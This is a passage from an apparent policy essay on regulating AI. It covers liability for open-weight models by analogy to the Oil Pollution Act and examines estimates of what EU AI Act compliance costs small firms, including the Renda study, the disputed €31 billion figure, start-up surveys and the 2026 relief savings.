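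The long delay that Ringleb and Wiggins describe is also less common in AI. A cyberattack usually does its damage within days or months, when the company behind the model may still exist. But victims may never learn which model the attacker used, so a small firm could escape paying even if it had plenty of money.

Open-weight models differ from oil shipments because copies of the same model can be in thousands of places at once. When a small carrier takes over an oil shipment, the large carrier no longer handles it. But the twelve-person security company can copy a model and fine-tune it for under $60 while the original developer keeps using the same model.

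This can happen without any company trying to avoid a rule. The developer may have released the weights to attract users, and the security company may never have heard of the threshold. Even if a dangerous capability had spread widely, a study that looked for firms bunching just below a size threshold, as they do in France, would find nothing unusual, so the absence of bunching would be weak evidence that an AI law had no leakage.

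Brooks's example also suggests that liability will work differently for open and closed models. By his account, US courts are more likely to hold a company responsible for a contractor if the company keeps control over the work. A lab keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers but loses it by releasing the weights. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the developer of an open-weight model would be less likely to pay for what others did with it, so higher damages would give the developer little extra reason to be careful about releasing it.

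The Oil Pollution Act dealt with carriers that could not pay by requiring ship operators to prove that they had enough money or insurance. The minimum, which rose from $150 to $1,200 per ton, depended on the size of the ship rather than the size of the company. An AI law could base a similar requirement on what a model can do, so that it would apply to a small firm with a dangerous model but not to a large firm with a harmless one.

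Ship owners found a way to delay the new requirement by changing a ship's operator, which let the ship apply under the old rules for up to three more years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 new applications a month, but it received 615 in December 1994, just before the deadline. Still, the Coast Guard knew who the owners were and could refuse a ship without a certificate. No regulator has that power over people who modify open-weight models anonymously.

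## What compliance costs small firms

Exempting small firms is worth some risk only if it saves them a lot of money. Published estimates of what a small firm would pay to comply with the EU's AI Act for one high-risk product range from under €30,000 to €600,000. Most of the difference comes from whether the estimate includes a new quality management system. Several of the figures come from the same 2021 study.

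### The study made for the European Commission

The Commission paid for that study while preparing the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) modelled an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each planned requirement would involve, estimated the hours each would take with a cost model from Germany's statistics office, and checked the results with experts and industry.

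| Requirement | Cost for one product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total to fall by around 36% by 2025, to roughly €18,700, because companies would do some of the work anyway and would get faster at it.

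A quality management system costs far more. They put a new one, including the assessment of one product, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. For smaller firms they used this formula, which treats part of the cost as fixed:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × staff ÷ 100

The fixed cost is about €167,000 to €236,000. The variable cost rises with the number of staff and is about €97,000 to €166,000 for a firm with 100. A firm with ten staff would therefore pay about €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year. A firm with 100 staff would pay €264,000 to €401,000, only about one and a half times as much.

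These figures are probably too high for a ten-person firm that makes a hiring tool. They are based mainly on one expert's numbers for a company with 100 employees, and they include one full-time employee, at €62,400 a year, to look after the system, whatever the firm's size. They also include outside audits, but the final Act lets makers of hiring tools assess their own products. Without the audits, the first year would cost about €130,000 to €185,000.

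Renda and colleagues left legal advice out of their cost estimate, though they found hourly rates of €250 to €1,600. Forty hours of advice would add €10,000 to €64,000.

### How 17% became €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published a much larger estimate in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller also put the cost for a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. Haataja and Bryson describe the Center as "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*.

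CEPS, the Brussels research centre that led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its numbers, probably by applying the 17% to all AI investment in the EU. The main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS had assumed made up 10% of the total. The full 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already.

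CEPS is right about the total. Including certification, the yearly estimates in its study add up to about €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025, a seventh of Mueller's figure. That sum assumes no firm has to set up a new quality system, but new systems would have to be very common to raise the total to Mueller's.

The objection to the €400,000 figure is weaker. CEPS suggested that Mueller had simply added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, but the study does the same and gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a firm with 100 staff. Mueller's mistake was to apply that figure to a small business, which the Center defined, according to Tech Monitor, as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a firm with 50 employees, the study's highest figure is €319,000.

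ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count the cost of the quality system at all, because most companies that make AI already have one. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but not for a new company selling hiring software. Renda and colleagues expected small firms to be less likely to have one.

The Commission also told Tech Monitor that companies had to make their products accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that in that case nobody needed the law. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. If the Commission is right about normal practice, the duties cost careful firms little and fall mainly on careless ones, which is a reason not to exempt them for being small.

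Later industry estimates are higher. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimates that a 50-person firm would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The low end of that initial range is almost the same as the highest figure Renda and colleagues give for a firm of that size.

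### How many start-ups expected to be high-risk

The total saving from an exemption depends on how many firms would otherwise bear the cost of compliance. appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered 113 AI start-ups in the EU and concluded that 33% to 50% of their systems would be high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%.

The upper figure seems to include start-ups that were unsure how their system would be classed. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reports that nearly 33% of the start-ups classed their own system as high-risk and another 15% were unsure. About a third had not been familiar with the planned law before the survey. All of the start-ups were also responding to a draft, and the final Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks from the high-risk category.

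Start-ups that expected trouble with the law may have been keener to answer, and respondents had a reason to overstate the burden. appliedAI also found that 73% of the venture capital firms it asked expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive. ActuIA counts only seven such firms in the survey. No whole number of firms out of seven gives 73%, so one of those figures must be wrong, but the sample was clearly tiny.

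A later study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, sorted 628 start-ups and more than 2,400 uses of AI into the Act's risk levels without relying on start-ups to classify themselves. Bavaria's digital ministry funded the study through a programme that helps firms comply. It too found more high-risk start-ups than people commonly assume. I would therefore trust the direction of the 2022 result more than its size.

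### What the 2026 reliefs were expected to save

The EU's 2026 amendments extended some of the reliefs for SMEs to small mid-caps. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that this would save €2.5 million a year, or €2,000 for each of 1,250 firms. The €2,000 figure assumes that each firm would save a quarter of the roughly €8,000 that the 2021 study gave as the cost of documents and user information.

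The number of firms seems to be wrong. The Commission started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that 10% of the developers have high-risk systems:

38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520

At €2,000 each, 520 firms would save about €1 million a year. The same method reproduces the Commission's estimate that about 7,000 SMEs could gain from a simpler quality management system. The Commission did not estimate how much they would save because it lacked reliable evidence, although the quality system is the most expensive item for a small firm. If simpler rules saved each of the 7,000 just €10,000, the total would be €70 million.

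The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimates total savings of €297 million to €433 million. Extending the reliefs to small mid-caps accounts for less than 1% of that. More than half comes from dropping the duty to train staff in AI, which would save up to €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies with ten or more employees. The final law weakened that duty rather than abolishing it, so the real saving is probably smaller.

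Larger savings figures have also circulated. Eunews attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to reliefs for small firms, which matches the sum of the staff training and small mid-cap figures. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) mentions savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital laws. The German AI Association quoted the €5 billion in a paper that was only about the AI amendments.

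### What companies told interviewers

The same association supported an interview study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society.

Companies named documentation as one of the heaviest burdens. The forklift maker Jungheinrich said it would have to keep 20 or 50 documents up to date. The head of a health technology start-up said such a firm "has to hire both the CTO and the regulatory officer from day one". Some companies avoided high-risk products altogether, an effect that estimates of paperwork would not include.

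Fifteen interviews can show what kinds of costs arise, but not how common or large they are. Two participants said the Act was about a thousand pages long, but it takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal.

In an earlier paper on the same interviews, Hacker and colleagues concluded that the Act was "not the main obstacle". Companies struggled more with overlaps between EU laws. The bank N26, for example, saw about 90% overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German rules on managing banks' risks. Merging the two checks would save money without exempting anyone.

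One participant complained that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage because others ignored it while no authority was enforcing it. Enforcement would help the firms just above the threshold with that problem, but an exemption would not.

### The same cost at two firms

Suppose a firm with 10 staff and one with 1,000 each launch one high-risk product. At an assumed €150,000 per employee, their revenues are €1.5 million and €150 million. The first row of the table uses a fixed cost of €200,000, near the middle of the study's range. The incident report and registration costs are Commission estimates from 2025.

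| Cost | Share of revenue, 10 staff | Share of revenue, 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| New quality system, first year: €200,000 | 13% | 0.13% |
| Quality system, later years: €71,400 | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| The five product requirements: €29,277 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| One incident report: €440 | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| Registering a system: €100 | 0.007% | 0.00007% |

The small firm could probably afford everything except the quality system, which might cost more than the firm's profit in the first year. For a start-up without revenue, it is better to compare compliance costs with savings. If it has €1 million in the bank and spends €80,000 a month, a €200,000 compliance cost means it runs out of money two and a half months sooner.

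However, the small firm's tool might rank 50,000 job applicants a year. The quality system would then cost €4 per applicant in the first year and about €1.40 afterwards. That could be good value if the system prevented many unfair rejections, and its value depends more on the number of applicants than on the number of staff.

### Audits in Illinois and explanations in Colorado

Revenue is a poor measure of what a frontier developer can afford. The Illinois audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. If it cost $2 million a year, a figure chosen for illustration, it would take less than 0.4% of such a company's revenue. The same audit would take 10% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 million, which is an argument for exempting it. But that lab has also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $140 million at the round prices used earlier, and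 the audit would add 1.4% to that cost.

Colorado's 2026 Act requires deployers to explain unfavourable decisions, and the cost of doing so grows with the number of decisions. If an explanation takes 15 minutes at $40 an hour, an employer that rejects 300 applicants spends $3,000 and one that rejects 30,000 spends $300,000. Bradford's argument about fixed costs therefore gives little reason to exempt the smaller employer from such a duty, though it gives more reason to exempt that employer from the risk management programme that the 2024 Act would have required.

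### Forecasts without a measure of harm

All the European estimates of what the high-risk duties cost are forecasts, since those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Data on actual spending will still leave uncertainty, judging by the widely differing surveys that Renda and colleagues collected on what firms had spent on the EU's data protection regulation. In one, 51% of small businesses had spent €1,000 to €50,000 and 18% had spent more. In another, by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of SMEs had spent over $100,000.

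Surveys also mix different kinds of cost. TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays because of regulation, with average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. Losses from delayed launches are real but separate from money spent on compliance, and an exemption from the AI Act would not remove delays that other laws cause.

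The Commission's interests also changed. It had reason to prefer low cost estimates in 2021, when it was defending a new law, and high estimates of savings in 2025, when it was promoting simplification.

None of these estimates compares the cost of a duty with the harm it prevents. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for the 2026 amendments, which it called technical. Whether a saving of €2,000 per firm is worthwhile depends on what inspectors would have found in the missing paperwork.

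### Duties cheap enough for every firm

Incident reporting is the best candidate for a duty without a size exemption. The Commission's estimate of €440 assumes 12 hours of staff time and covers cybersecurity incidents under other EU laws, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of reporting AI incidents. Small firms that the Commission consulted put the cost at €500 to €35,000, including related costs. Even €35,000 would be 2.3% of the ten-person firm's revenue, and the firm would pay it only after something had gone wrong.

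A firm can report only what it notices, so it also needs to keep records, at an estimated €4,390 per product in the 2021 study. Adding basic information for users brings this to about €8,000, or 0.5% of the small firm's revenue, and registration costs almost nothing.

A duty that is cheap to comply with can still fail if firms ignore it. The EU's cybersecurity agency collected 1,340 incident reports in 2024, while the Commission's assumptions imply about 189,000 incidents a year at the firms covered by several reporting laws. Many of those incidents were probably too minor to report, but the Commission acknowledges that under-reporting is a long-standing problem.

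The estimates do not cover tests for dangerous capabilities, because the high-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring and credit. Running such a test can be cheap, as it was for the UK institute's simulated network attack. Building the test and interpreting the results would cost much more, but a public institute could do most of that work once for many firms.
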